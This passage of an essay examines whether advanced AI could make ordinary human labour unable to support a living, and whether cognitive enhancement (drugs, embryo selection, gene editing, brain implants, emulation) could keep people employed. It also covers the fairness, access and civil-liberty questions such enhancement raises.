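Some customers want a person to do the work. Restrepo doubts that this preference would last if machines provided much better service. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows its patient perfectly and never gets tired, and asks who would still insist on a human one. If he is right, the preference for a person only increases the computing power needed to replace a worker. That seems plausible for therapy but less so for a football match or a friend's wedding speech, where the person is part of what people want. More computing power can't replace that person, so the cost of a machine would not limit the wage.

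*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that the owners of AI will spend some of their gains on things that other people make or do, and that people, unlike horses, can use new technology and capital to become more productive. It concedes that comparative advantage does not guarantee people enough to eat, and calls its case plausible and supported by history but "not a mathematical deduction".

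Workers' total pay could rise even as their share of output fell, if output grew enough to make up for it. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays its workers 50. AI then raises output to 2,000, and buyers spend 5% of that on work done by people. Total pay doubles to 100, although labour's share has fallen from 50% to 5%. If buyers spent only 2%, total pay would drop to 40. The pay could also be spread unevenly. A few famous performers could take most of it, and much of the remaining work would have to be done near the customers, which would help people in Ohio more than people in Malawi.

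Other work may survive because machines cannot do it, or because the law does not let them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents conduct open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, so this evidence could soon be out of date. The law could be a longer-lasting barrier. Korinek and Suh find that if societies reserved enough jobs for people, such as judge and priest, wages could keep rising even when full automation was technically possible.

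Kapoor and colleagues call AI transformative, but they mainly argue that people and organizations will set the pace of change more than the technology does. AI may well find new drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials still take years. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe similar work by the economist Ben Jones, who finds that experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would slow innovation even if machine intelligence were unlimited. An earlier paper by Narayanan and Kapoor, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, argued that the adoption of AI in safety-critical work lags decades behind its invention.

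A lag of decades would be long enough for many people to reach retirement, even if the premise still held in the long run. But it would not protect everyone equally. Agrawal and colleagues also summarize research by Manning and Aguirre, who identified 7.2 million American workers with high exposure to AI and little capacity to adapt, concentrated in clerical and administrative jobs. The bookkeeper in Ohio could easily be one of them. Kapoor and colleagues also don't want all the delays to last. They would like drug testing to be faster, for instance, and they criticize people who treat existing professions as fixed.

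### American pay and jobs in 2026

International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that wages and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income the economy generates, in the third quarter of 2026. The United States is on course for its first year with that share below half since records began in 1929. Total pay could still have risen after inflation, because gross domestic income grew at a real annual rate of 4.4%, or about 1.1% in the quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*. Labour's share would have had to fall by more than half a percentage point in those three months for total real pay to shrink. Profits rose by $206 billion that quarter, after rising by $384 billion in the previous one.

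Labor's share in businesses outside farming, a narrower measure, is also at a record low, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. But most of the decline is too old for recent AI to have caused it. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, charts a drop from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) quotes the Federal Reserve official Michael Barr as dating the start of the fall to 2001. AI may be responsible for some of the latest decline, but its effect can't be separated from the older trend in these totals.

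There is also little sign yet of mass layoffs. International Business Times reported in early December that weekly claims for unemployment benefits had fallen to their lowest in decades. But claims count people who have lost jobs, so they miss graduates who never find a first one. Even good figures on pay and jobs would be limited evidence about transformative AI. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages are close to their peak when machines can do 80% of tasks, but most of the gain is gone by the time machines can do 90%.

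### When the premise holds

Unenhanced people in general would be unable to earn a living only if three conditions held. First, machines would have to be able to do nearly everything that people now pay one another to do, including work for which customers currently prefer a person. Second, firms would have to be able to add machines so cheaply that it was worth using them even for the tasks people do best. These two conditions would make labour's share of income tiny, but people might still be able to live on their wages. The third condition is that something people need, such as housing or energy, stays scarce enough for the machines' owners to outbid them for it.

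Some unenhanced people could become unable to earn a living much sooner than most. A bookkeeper's pay could fall below her cost of living while nurses and musicians were doing well, if machines could do her work and she could not move into nursing or music. Slow adoption would give her more time to find other work, and a shortage of computing power could keep her wages up while it lasted. Even with very capable machines, most unenhanced people could still earn a living if enough well-paid work remained that only people could do, and most people were able to do it.

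## Whether cognitive enhancement could keep people in work

If machines pushed the pay for ordinary human work below the cost of living, people might try to earn more by enhancing their minds. The second step of the argument that the two promises conflict is that people would need substantial enhancement to participate in the economy. The hope that enhancement will keep them in work also assumes that it would be enough.

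The earlier example of the 10-cent wage shows roughly how much enhancement might be enough. The person makes one unit of product B an hour, and competition from AI workers keeps its price at 10 cents. An enhancement that doubled the person's output would raise the wage to 20 cents an hour. To earn $2 an hour, the person would have to make 20 units an hour, or 40 if the machines then became twice as fast and the price halved. People would need a smaller improvement in work that machines do badly, and would probably move into that work. But the improvement they need would keep growing for as long as the machines improve.

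### Drugs and genes

Drugs are the fastest-acting form of enhancement. Stimulants such as caffeine and modafinil change how brain cells signal to one another, and mainly help people stay awake and concentrate. Their effects on healthy, rested people are generally small, but a small effect could still be valuable if enough people shared it. In a hypothetical example that a reader posted on the blog Astral Codex Ten, all of the world's 10 million scientists take a safe, cheap drug that improves all-round mental performance by 1%. By the simplest calculation, that would be like adding 100,000 scientists. But each scientist would be only 1% better, which is little help to someone whose output is a tenth of a machine's.

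Embryo selection works on the next generation. A fertility clinic tests the DNA of several embryos and calculates a polygenic score for each, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. The parents choose which embryo to implant. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, made the best-known early projections. They assumed that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about 11.5 points. Choosing the best of a hundred would gain about 19, because each extra embryo adds less than the one before. Shulman and Bostrom expected significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, unless laboratories learned to make eggs and sperm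 from stem cells, which would let clinics select over several generations without waiting for any children to grow up.

The size of the gain depends on how much of the variation in IQ the score can predict. Siblings have about half the genetic variance of the whole population, so if the score predicts a fraction *r*² of the variation, the expected gain from ten embryos is roughly 1.54 × 15 × √(*r*²/2). Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* used data from 2016 and 2017 to put *r*² at up to about 33%, for a gain of 9 points. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* argues for an upper bound of 6 points, or about ten months of extra schooling if parents select for education instead. According to a comment on the website Aporia, the online calculator of the embryo-screening company Herasight shows about 7 points, which implies an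 *r*² of about 18%.

Some parents are already choosing embryos this way. *The "Smarter" Babies of Silicon Valley* describes a family, the Collinses, whose selected embryo scored in the 99th percentile for its chance of exceptionally high intelligence. If the score predicts 18% of the variation in IQ, an embryo in the 99th percentile has an expected IQ of only about 115, compared with 135 for a person whose measured IQ is in the 99th percentile. Part of that advantage would come from the parents' own high scores, so the family would have had it without selection. A child selected in 2027 will turn 22 in 2049, so the first effects on the workforce are more than two decades away.

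Gene editing changes an embryo's DNA instead of choosing among embryos. In principle it could achieve much more, because selection can only use variants that the parents already carry. The best-known tool, CRISPR, cuts DNA at a chosen place so that scientists can alter it there. *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement* reports that the first babies with edited DNA, Lulu and Nana, were born in China in 2018 after a widely condemned experiment by He Jiankui. He Jiankui was trying to make them resistant to HIV, not to raise their intelligence.

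The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2019), in *Yesterday's Child*, judged that gene editing for enhancement was still well beyond current abilities, mostly because scientists know too little about which genes produce which traits. Many genes influence intelligence, and they interact with one another and with the environment. A polygenic score can predict a trait from variants that merely sit close to the ones that affect it, so it does not necessarily identify the ones to edit. Researchers would also have to wait years to find out whether an edit had worked. No one has yet shown that editing raised a person's intelligence.

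None of the genetic methods would help either bookkeeper, since both are adults.

### Brain implants and ten bits per second

A brain-computer interface records the activity of brain cells through electrodes, and software learns to turn the patterns into cursor movements or letters. In March 2026, China became the first country to approve an invasive interface for clinical use, according to Chu's *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology* (2026). *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (China Daily, 2026) reports that a paralysed patient in Shanghai became the first person to receive a commercially approved implant. By November, doctors had written 12 commercial prescriptions for the approved device, and about 120 people in China had had an implant of some kind for over a month, according to *今年是中国脑机接口的临床应用元年* (澎湃新闻 [The Paper], 2026).

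Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, has had more than 30 participants. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has let it begin a pivotal trial, whose results could support an application to sell the device. People with ALS, a disease that causes gradual paralysis, may be eligible. Companies are currently trying to restore abilities that patients have lost, but Contrary Research, which writes for investors, says that Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once the technology has proved safe.

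In one 2026 study, two paralysed people typed by attempting finger movements that matched the keys of a virtual keyboard. Smithsonian Magazine's *An Experimental Brain Implant Allows People With Paralysis to Type Their Thoughts* reports that one reached 110 characters a minute with 95% accuracy and the other 47 with 81%. The faster speed is about 22 words a minute, which another researcher told Scientific American was among the fastest yet for typing with this part of the brain. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) relays Neuralink's reports of typing at 40 words a minute and of one man who controlled a cursor at more than 10 bits per second in his first week. The company says able-bodied people use a mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second.

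One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) used this unit to compare human activities, counting only the differences that matter to the task. For typing, they counted which keys are struck but not how hard. A fast typist hits ten keys a second, but English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. The table compares some of Zheng and Meister's figures with those for implants, also counting one bit per character for implant typing.

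| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits | 5 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Typing English at 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorizing a shuffled deck of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, measured by the sounds | 39 |
| Typing by implant at 22 words a minute | 1.8 |
| Typing by implant at 40 words a minute | 3.3 |
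| Moving a cursor by implant, best Neuralink result | over 10 |

Musk has said that people need implants because their fingers are too slow to keep up with AI. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he predicted rates of 100 and then 1,000 bits per second, and perhaps a million within five years. Zheng and Meister think he has misunderstood the problem. They give the example of people who study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. Specifying one arrangement of the cube takes about 65 bits, and a record-holder studied his for 5.5 seconds, so he took in about 12 bits per second. If finger speed were the limit, he should have studied the cube much faster than he solved it, but the two stages took similar amounts of time. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk could just use a telephone, because they expect his brain to communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second however many electrodes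 he uses.

The figure depends on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites estimates for speech of about 39 bits per second at the level of sounds and 13 at the level of words. These differ by a factor of three, far less than the factor of 100,000 that Musk's hopes require. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a far higher rate. But he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

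Matt Angle makes a similar objection about the body in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Just describing the positions of 14 groups of joints ten times a second, with ten possible positions for each, takes about 465 bits per second. He adds that people want to see and move for themselves, and would not be satisfied with a machine that described the view and moved for them. Angle runs an implant company, Paradromics, which measured its device's capacity at over 200 bits per second in its own tests. His points are good reasons for a paralysed person to want a faster implant, but they do not show that anybody could think faster with one.

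In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) points out that all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies for fixed tasks, so they cannot rule out a faster stream of plans inside the brain. He doubts that more electrodes would let people use it, because a better implant would also pick up words that its user was only considering or had decided not to say. The user has to recognize and confirm a sentence before it counts as theirs, and as implants pick up more, this step increasingly limits how fast the user can communicate. Jiang accepts that software can still save time by predicting what the user wants.

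The most important objection for employment is that employers don't pay workers by the bit. A surgeon's decision whether to operate may carry only one bit of information and still be very valuable. But a low information rate does limit how much a person can direct or check. A manager who reads 250 words a minute and oversees fifty AI agents, each writing 60 words a minute, can read a twelfth of the 3,000 words they produce each minute. An implant that doubled her reading speed would raise that share to a sixth, but it would fall back to a twelfth if her employer added another fifty agents.

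### Emulated brains and ordinary AI tools

A brain emulation would be a computer model of one person's brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person does. To make one, researchers would need to scan the connections among the brain's cells, work out how each cell responds to the others, and run the model. Zheng and Meister estimate that recording the strength of every connection would take at most about 50 terabytes, which would fit on a few hard drives. Storage is a much smaller obstacle than getting the information out of a brain and interpreting it. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so no gains have been measured, and any date for the first emulation is a guess.

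Emulation is still the route that would change the economics most, because a human mind could run faster and in many copies. But this might not help the person who was scanned. If a firm emulated a good bookkeeper and ran a thousand copies, the original would have to compete with them, and competition among the copies would push their pay towards the cost of the computers. Philosophers also disagree about whether an emulation would be the same person or somebody new with the same memories. If it would be somebody new, emulation would not keep the original bookkeeper in the economy.

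Ordinary AI tools are a borderline case, but they do not count as enhancement on the definition used here because they leave the user's own mental capacities unchanged. Someone who learns statistics from an AI tutor does keep a new ability, which meets the definition read literally, but people usually call that education rather than enhancement. Some philosophers would draw the line elsewhere, because they regard a notebook that its owner constantly relies on as part of the owner's mind. An implant that only passed questions to a chatbot would also be hard to classify, because it would be inside the skull but its user would be no cleverer when the connection failed.

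Whether a tool counts as an enhancement matters less for earning a living than whether an employer could buy the tool without hiring the person. Tools have advantages over implants because they need no surgery and their makers can replace them every few months. Like caffeine, they already reach very large numbers of workers. But if a tool can do a task by itself, a competitor can use it for that task without employing anyone.

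### When an employer would keep the human part

When people and machines do a job together, an employer has reason to keep the people only while they add more than they cost, including their wages and any delays they cause. Suppose an AI program processes insurance claims, and a clerk who checks its work prevents $60 worth of mistakes an hour but causes delays that cost $20. The employer can pay her up to $40 an hour. If a better program makes half as many mistakes, she prevents only $30 worth and can earn at most $10 an hour.

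Suppose an enhancement lets her catch 50% more mistakes. With the better program, she would prevent $45 worth of mistakes an hour and cause $20 worth of delay, so she could earn up to $25. If the program's mistakes then halved again, she would prevent $22.50 worth and could earn up to $2.50. Without the enhancement, she would prevent only $15 worth, and the employer would lose money even if she worked for free. The enhancement would keep her employable for longer, but eventually at a wage she couldn't live on.

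Workers who are slower than the machines they work with can become more valuable for a time. Suppose a job takes nine hours of machine work and one hour of a person's work. If the machine becomes 100 times faster, the job takes about 65 minutes, 60 of which are the person's part. An enhancement that made the person 20% faster would now shorten the job by about 15%, so the employer might pay well for it. But the slower people are compared with machines, the more an employer also gains by replacing them. If the machine could do the person's part as quickly as its own, the job would take about six minutes.

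Machines also have advantages that few enhancements could match. A firm that develops one good AI bookkeeper can run a million copies of it, while clinics would have to enhance a million people one by one. Zheng and Meister assume that computing power doubles every two years. At that rate, if parents chose an embryo for its predicted IQ in 2027, computing power would grow about 2,000-fold by the time the child turned 22 in 2049. Computing power determines how many copies a firm can afford, though it is not the same as ability. If machine output per dollar also doubled every two years, a 10% improvement in a worker's output would offset about three months of that progress, and a tenfold improvement would offset less than seven years.

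Zheng and Meister add that AI programs may play StarCraft against people only if they slow down to a human rate of action. They expect that after the last human driver retires, engineers will rebuild the roads for machines that process information at kilobits per second. They say people should then keep off the roads because they would be too slow, like snails on a highway.

Many jobs may never work like that, because the person contributes something other than speed, such as authority. A judge's signature matters because the law gives the judge the power to decide, and a program does not gain that power by being faster. Jiang notes that law and ethics also depend on being able to attribute a statement or decision to somebody who meant it. This is a good reply to the bottleneck argument as long as the law stays the same. But an unenhanced judge has just as much authority as an enhanced one,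 so the reply also counts against the claim that people need enhancement to participate.

Work that depends on trust is similar. A patient may want a human doctor to confirm a machine's diagnosis because the doctor has no ties to the company that sold the machine. The doctor has to understand the case well enough to notice a mistake, and enhancement might help with that. If machines had a long record of being right more often than the doctors checking them, patients would have less reason to pay for the check, though some would probably still do so.

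People also know what people want, and a machine with no wants of its own needs somebody to tell it what to make. Ten bits per second is enough for that. In Zheng and Meister's example, a paralysed person gets a drink from a robot by saying "Siri: sip beer". But that person is a customer, and customers aren't normally paid for saying what they want. To earn a living from this knowledge, a worker must understand other people's wants better than a machine that can ask them directly. Enhancement might even be a disadvantage if it made the worker less like the customers.

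The most ambitious reply is that enhancement could go so deep that no separate human part remained for an employer to remove. If most of someone's thinking ran on added hardware, they might be as fast as any machine and get cheaper to run every year. An employer could still ask whether the remaining biological part contributed enough to justify its cost, or whether it slowed down the rest. A person who owned the whole system could choose to keep that part anyway, but they would need enough wealth to compete at a disadvantage, which neither bookkeeper has.

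### Yesterday's children

Enhanced people would compete with one another as well as with machines. In *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015), Sparrow warned of an "enhanced rat race", in which each enhanced generation risks losing jobs and other important goods to the next. In 2019 he extended the argument to gene editing. He argued that editing for enhancement is far enough off that discussing it now makes sense only if the technology will improve quickly. In that case, children conceived in 2035 will have better enhancements than those conceived in 2030, but worse ones than those conceived in 2040. Because large changes have to be made in the embryo, people cannot receive the later enhancements themselves, so every enhanced person becomes obsolete, in extreme cases before birth.

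Suppose genetic enhancement raised the average IQ of newborns by one point each year. A 40-year-old would then compete with 22-year-olds who are on average 18 points ahead, and a typical 40-year-old would score below almost nine in ten of them. Experience would make up for some of that gap. Sparrow suggests that rapid progress in enhancement could greatly shorten the period of life in which people can participate fully in society. Parents would also never have a good time to conceive, since waiting would always give their child better genes.

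Workers' skills already go out of date, but Sparrow argues that people can retrain, that an outdated skill usually affects only one area of life, and that people see their genes as more central to who they are. He also worries that someone whose genes were once the best available but are now outdated might seem more like a product than a person. A treatment that restores health does not have this effect, because a healthy person stays healthy when doctors invent a better treatment.

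Most of the replies concern the speed of progress. Bioethics Today's *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative* objects that the argument rests on speculation that gene editing will advance rapidly. Sparrow also doubts that progress will be exponential, and says he accepts the assumption only to show advocates of enhancement where it leads. John Danaher, in *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, agrees that rapid obsolescence is a problem advocates need to address, but notes that even Sparrow does not think it settles the case against enhancement. Someone with outdated enhancements could still be healthier and cleverer than they would have been without any. Sparrow also grants that people could update non-genetic enhancements, such as drugs or implant software.

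The objection about speed is less helpful to anyone who wants enhancement to keep people employable alongside AI. If gene editing advances slowly, Sparrow's problem mostly goes away, but the edited children fall behind AI. If it advances quickly enough to keep up with AI, each generation falls behind the next. Enhancements that adults can update avoid this dilemma, but existing ones do not make a healthy person much better at anything.

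### More able people, the same number of jobs

Enhancement would change how people rank against one another much more easily than how they compare with machines. A gain of seven IQ points moves an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 68th. If a hundred people are competing for twenty remaining jobs, that gain could easily decide who gets one. If all hundred make the same gain, the same twenty people will probably be hired. There would be more jobs only if enhanced people could do something that buyers wanted and machines could not do as cheaply.

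Cognitive enhancement could keep people in work for a while. Machines might overtake unenhanced people in some kinds of work before they overtake enhanced people, and during that period enhancement would be both necessary and sufficient for those jobs. The period would be short if the gains were as small as those from today's drugs. An enormous leap could make it longer, but emulation, the most likely source of such a leap, would also produce cheap copies of people who could compete for the same work. Outside that period, people would keep their jobs mainly because of the law, trust or customers' preferences, and most of those jobs would be open to unenhanced people too.

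A delay can still be worth having. If the bookkeeper in Ohio is 57, ten more years of decent pay would take her to retirement. But the drugs she could take this year have the smallest projected gains, while the largest come from methods that begin with an embryo or a scanned brain.

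## Refusal, unequal access and the standing of unenhanced people

An enhancement that kept people in work would do so only for those who had it. The argument that the two promises conflict therefore assumes that many people will be unable or unwilling to be enhanced. The number would depend on their reasons, because some reasons would disappear if enhancement became cheap and safe, while others would remain.

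### Why people might go without

Cost is the easiest obstacle to remove. Someone who wants an implant but can't afford it needs a subsidy or a lower price, and successful technologies usually get cheaper. A one-time subsidy may not be enough, since an implant could need repairs and new software for the rest of its user's life.

Money does much less to remove barriers of age and biology. Adults are too old for most genetic methods. They can take drugs or get implants, but a drug may not work for a particular person, and a bleeding disorder may make the brain surgery for an implant too dangerous.

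Other people could be enhanced but fear it would harm them. In *The Ethics of Genetic Enhancement*, Anomaly and Johnson think it is reasonable to be wary while nobody knows all the effects of altering complex traits, but they add that this doesn't justify permanent fear. A good safety record would reassure some of these people, but building one for a genetic change could take a lifetime, because some effects might appear only in old age.

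Finally, some people refuse on principle, as the architect does. She would turn down an enhancement that was free, safe and certain to work.

When parents refuse embryo selection or gene editing, their child is the one who goes without. If the architect had a daughter and declined to screen her embryos, the daughter would grow up unenhanced without having refused anything. Anomaly and Johnson quote the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, under which couples should select, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. It is unclear whether the daughter could complain, since selecting another embryo would have produced a different child. She would have a better case if her parents had refused to edit her genes, because she would probably still have been the same person after editing.

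### What people say they would want

The most useful survey is from 2021, when the Pew Research Center asked American adults whether they would want a computer chip implant that let them process information better. Seventy-eight percent said no and 20% said yes. Fifty-six percent thought widespread use of such chips would be a bad idea for society, 13% thought it would be a good idea, and 31% were not sure. A majority expected people to feel pressure to get one. When Pew asked a similar question in 2016, about two-thirds did not want an implant.

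Vanian (2022), in *Most people say they’re cool with having chips implanted in their brains*, gives the sample as 10,260 adults and interprets the results much more positively. In the survey, 59% said that being able to turn an implant on and off would make the technology more acceptable. Vanian writes that six in ten Americans would consider an implant on that condition, but someone can find the technology more acceptable and still not want a chip. The answer does suggest that some of the reluctance is about losing control, which better design might reduce.

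Surveys in many countries have found that people are more wary of enhancement than of treatment. Pew Research Center's *Computer chips in human brains* (2024) notes that in 2021 majorities favoured brain chips for therapeutic purposes, with less support for other uses. In 2016, 48% of Americans said they would want gene editing to help prevent disease in their own babies, and 50% said they would not. Given the wariness about enhancement, support for editing a baby to make it cleverer would presumably be lower.

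These figures are a weak guide to how many people would keep refusing enhancement. Pew's survey on brain chips covered only Americans and predates ChatGPT. It also asked what people would want, not what they would do if their colleagues all had implants and their own pay was falling.

### How a free choice becomes compulsory in effect

Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, describes two ways voluntary enhancement could lead to unwanted enhancement, one of which is competition. Once some people are enhanced, others may need to enhance themselves to keep what they had, which Douglas says might count as a soft form of coercion. *Enhancement and Civic Virtue* traces the fear of this kind of competitive arms race to books by Francis Fukuyama and Bill McKibben from the early 2000s.

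Suppose two bookkeepers compete for work worth 100 a year. If they are equally able, they earn 50 each. If only one is enhanced, she earns 80 and her rival earns 20. The expense, side effects and risk of enhancement are together equivalent to losing 20 a year. If her rival refuses enhancement, a bookkeeper is left with 60 if she accepts it and 50 if she refuses. If her rival accepts, she is left with 30 if she accepts and 20 if she refuses. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each is better off accepting whatever the other does, but if both accept, they divide the work equally again and are left with 30 each instead of 50.

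The result changes if enhancement also creates something of value. Douglas reports Buchanan's view that enhanced people would be more productive, which would benefit everyone else through lower prices, faster science and better responses to pandemics and climate change. Suppose each enhancement gives both bookkeepers such a benefit. The table shows what they are left with for three sizes of benefit.

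| Benefit to each person from each enhancement | Neither enhanced | Only one enhanced: her result | Only one enhanced: her rival's result | Both enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 each | 60 | 20 | 30 each |
| 15 | 50 each | 75 | 35 | 60 each |
| 30 | 50 each | 90 | 50 | 90 each |

Enhancing still pays whatever the other person does, but once the benefit exceeds 10, both come out ahead if both enhance. Someone who refuses while her rival enhances, however, is worse off than before unless the benefit is at least 30. Between 10 and 30, the enhanced bookkeeper could afford to make up her rival's loss, though nothing in the market would make her do so. With a benefit of 15, she could give her rival 15 of her 75, leaving herself 60 and bringing her rival back to 50.

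Anomaly and Johnson would call the extra work she wins a positional good, one whose value depends on how many other people have it. They contrast it with all-purpose goods such as a healthy heart, which is worth having even if everyone else has one. A better mind is both, because it helps its owner get a job ahead of somebody else and find a mistake that nobody else would have found.

Competition with machines could also stop the race to enhance. If an enhanced bookkeeper always gets 80% of the work when competing with an unenhanced one, and enhancement brings no wider benefit, paying 20 for it is worthwhile only when the market is worth more than about 67. If AI took over most bookkeeping and left a market of 40, both bookkeepers would do better to refuse enhancement. Each would then earn 20, which might not be enough to live on.

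A ban could prevent a wasteful race, but Anomaly and Johnson warn that it might create a black market where only the rich could buy the enhancement. A ban would also give up whatever wider benefits the enhancement had. Gaining an advantage through enhancement isn't always wrong, either. Douglas imagines a student called Jane who can't afford the latest textbook and takes a cognition-enhancing drug that her classmates don't use. She puts them at a disadvantage, but they already had an unfair advantage over her.

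In Douglas's second route, resistance to enhancement may weaken as more people accept it, until a government feels able to require it by law. He points out that a belief in the economic benefits of primary education helped to make schooling compulsory. Governments might require enhancement for similar reasons. *What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want* describes the argument that advanced societies need increasing cognitive ability while ageing populations supply less, and raises the possibility of widespread enhancement in response. An employer or a licensing board could impose the requirement without a new law, for example by setting a test that unenhanced surgeons rarely pass.

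Some legal scholars have proposed a right called cognitive liberty, which *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* describes as both a freedom to use technologies that alter the mind and a protection against being forced to use them. This right would block compulsion by the state, but it would do little for the bookkeeper who refuses enhancement and earns 20, since nobody has forced her to do anything. She could use her right only if she had enough to live on without the work, which is one reason someone who doesn't want enhancement might care about having a stake.

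### Enhancement for everyone

The obvious remedy for unequal access is for governments to pay. James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist (someone who favours using technology to exceed present human limits), argued in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) that democratic states should make safe enhancements available to all their citizens. To address unequal access between countries, Buchanan, Tony Cole and Robert Keohane proposed an international institute in *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation* (2011). It would reward innovators for getting valuable inventions to poor people sooner and, as a last resort, could override patents in return for compensation. That might lower the price of a drug for the bookkeeper in Malawi, but an implant would still require hospitals that her country may not have.

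Chile has debated access to cognitive enhancement as part of its legislation on "neurorights", which concern the brain and mind. *On pharmacological neuroenhancement as part of the new neurorights' pioneering legislation* argues that cognitive liberty makes little sense for people who can't obtain the technology, and that equal access would calm fears of an enhanced elite exploiting everyone else. But it calls enhancement more of an elective wish than a basic need. That description would be hard to defend if people could not earn a living without enhancement.

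Public spending on enhancement is worthwhile only if the wider benefit is large enough. If enhancement only moves work from one bookkeeper to the other, a government that pays for both only transfers the cost to taxpayers. Anomaly and Johnson suggest that to decide what to subsidize, governments would probably have to work out which enhancements benefit other people and which harm them.

Universal access would help those who want enhancement but can't afford it. It might also reassure some of those who are afraid of it, if the public programme tested its products carefully and treated anyone they injured. It would do little for people whose age or biology rules enhancement out.

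Free enhancement would probably leave the architect worse off, because more of her competitors would accept it and each one who did would add to her disadvantage. It would also change how others saw her. Many people believe that a society should compensate people for bad luck but not for the results of their free choices, and they could say that she had chosen to fall behind. She could answer that she chose to refuse enhancement but did not choose how much refusing would disadvantage her, since that depends on what everybody else does and how they arrange the work.

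### Whether unenhanced people would keep their civil liberties

In his 2009 chapter *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement*, Wikler described the farm and the city and also asked what would happen to ordinary people's rights if only some people were enhanced. He starts from the fact that everyone above a certain threshold of competence now has the same liberty to run their own life, however much cleverer some are.

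But a majority can raise the threshold by making ordinary life more complicated. An enhanced majority might arrange contracts, finance and medicine to suit itself, so that a person of today's average intelligence could no longer deal with them safely. It would then have the same reason to supervise unenhanced people that today's majority gives for supervising people with intellectual disabilities. Overcoming Bias quotes Wikler as saying that enhanced people, presumably acting with good intentions, would be entitled to take away the rights of unenhanced people.

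Wikler considers the objection that the majority should not make life so difficult in the first place. He replies that nobody today recognizes a right to self-determination strong enough to rule out every arrangement that puts less talented people at a disadvantage. He also anticipates the suspicion that self-appointed guardians usually want power, and asks whether the majority has good grounds for it or whether "the shoes just hurt because they would be on our feet". Hanson likewise asks today's supporters of paternalism whether they would accept being ruled by people with greatly enhanced minds.

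Liberals can reply, fairly convincingly, that a person has the right to make her own decisions because she can understand her situation and act on her own reasons, and that she does not lose this ability when her neighbours become cleverer. This reply works better for personal decisions than for complex ones. The bookkeeper would still know whom she wanted to marry and what risks she was willing to take. But she might not understand a financial contract written by and for enhanced people, and she could lose her house by signing it.

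Even then, the case for taking away an unenhanced person's decisions is weaker than Wikler's answer suggests. Remedies that could help people with cognitive disabilities today, such as simpler contracts and plain explanations, might also protect her and leave the final choice to her. If they did, the wish to protect her would not justify taking that choice away. Wikler's argument is also a good reason to reconsider existing guardianship. Someone who finds the prospect of enhanced guardians intolerable should ask how many people now under supervision could manage with the same help.

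Political rights raise a similar problem. Douglas notes that democratic institutions are too complicated for some people with cognitive disabilities to take part in effectively, and that most people still think it acceptable to have such institutions. Greatly enhanced people might claim the same right to introduce institutions too sophisticated for anyone else. That could exclude unenhanced people from the dominant cooperative scheme even if they kept the vote, because they might not understand what they were voting on.

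### Whether enhanced people could matter more

Someone under supervision can still matter as much as anyone else. Philosophers use the term moral status for how much a being matters in its own right, including how strong the justification must be for harming it to benefit others. Most people accept killing a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human life, but would be horrified by killing a human to save a chimpanzee. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, asks what would follow if there were "supra-persons", whose psychological capacities exceeded ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals.

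Buchanan argued that enhanced people would have the same moral status as everyone else. Increasing the abilities that make someone a person, such as reasoning or answering for one's actions, produces a more able person, not a higher kind of being. People already differ greatly in these abilities, and few conclude that the cleverest have a stronger right to life.

McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about increases in existing abilities. But human self-consciousness apparently emerged from gradual enhancement of abilities that animals had, and further enhancement might produce something equally new. He imagines supra-persons who directly experience other people's mental states while reflecting on them from their own point of view. This capacity might make them better moral agents than empathy makes us. He finds it "too congenial to be true" that the only important threshold lies just below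 human beings.

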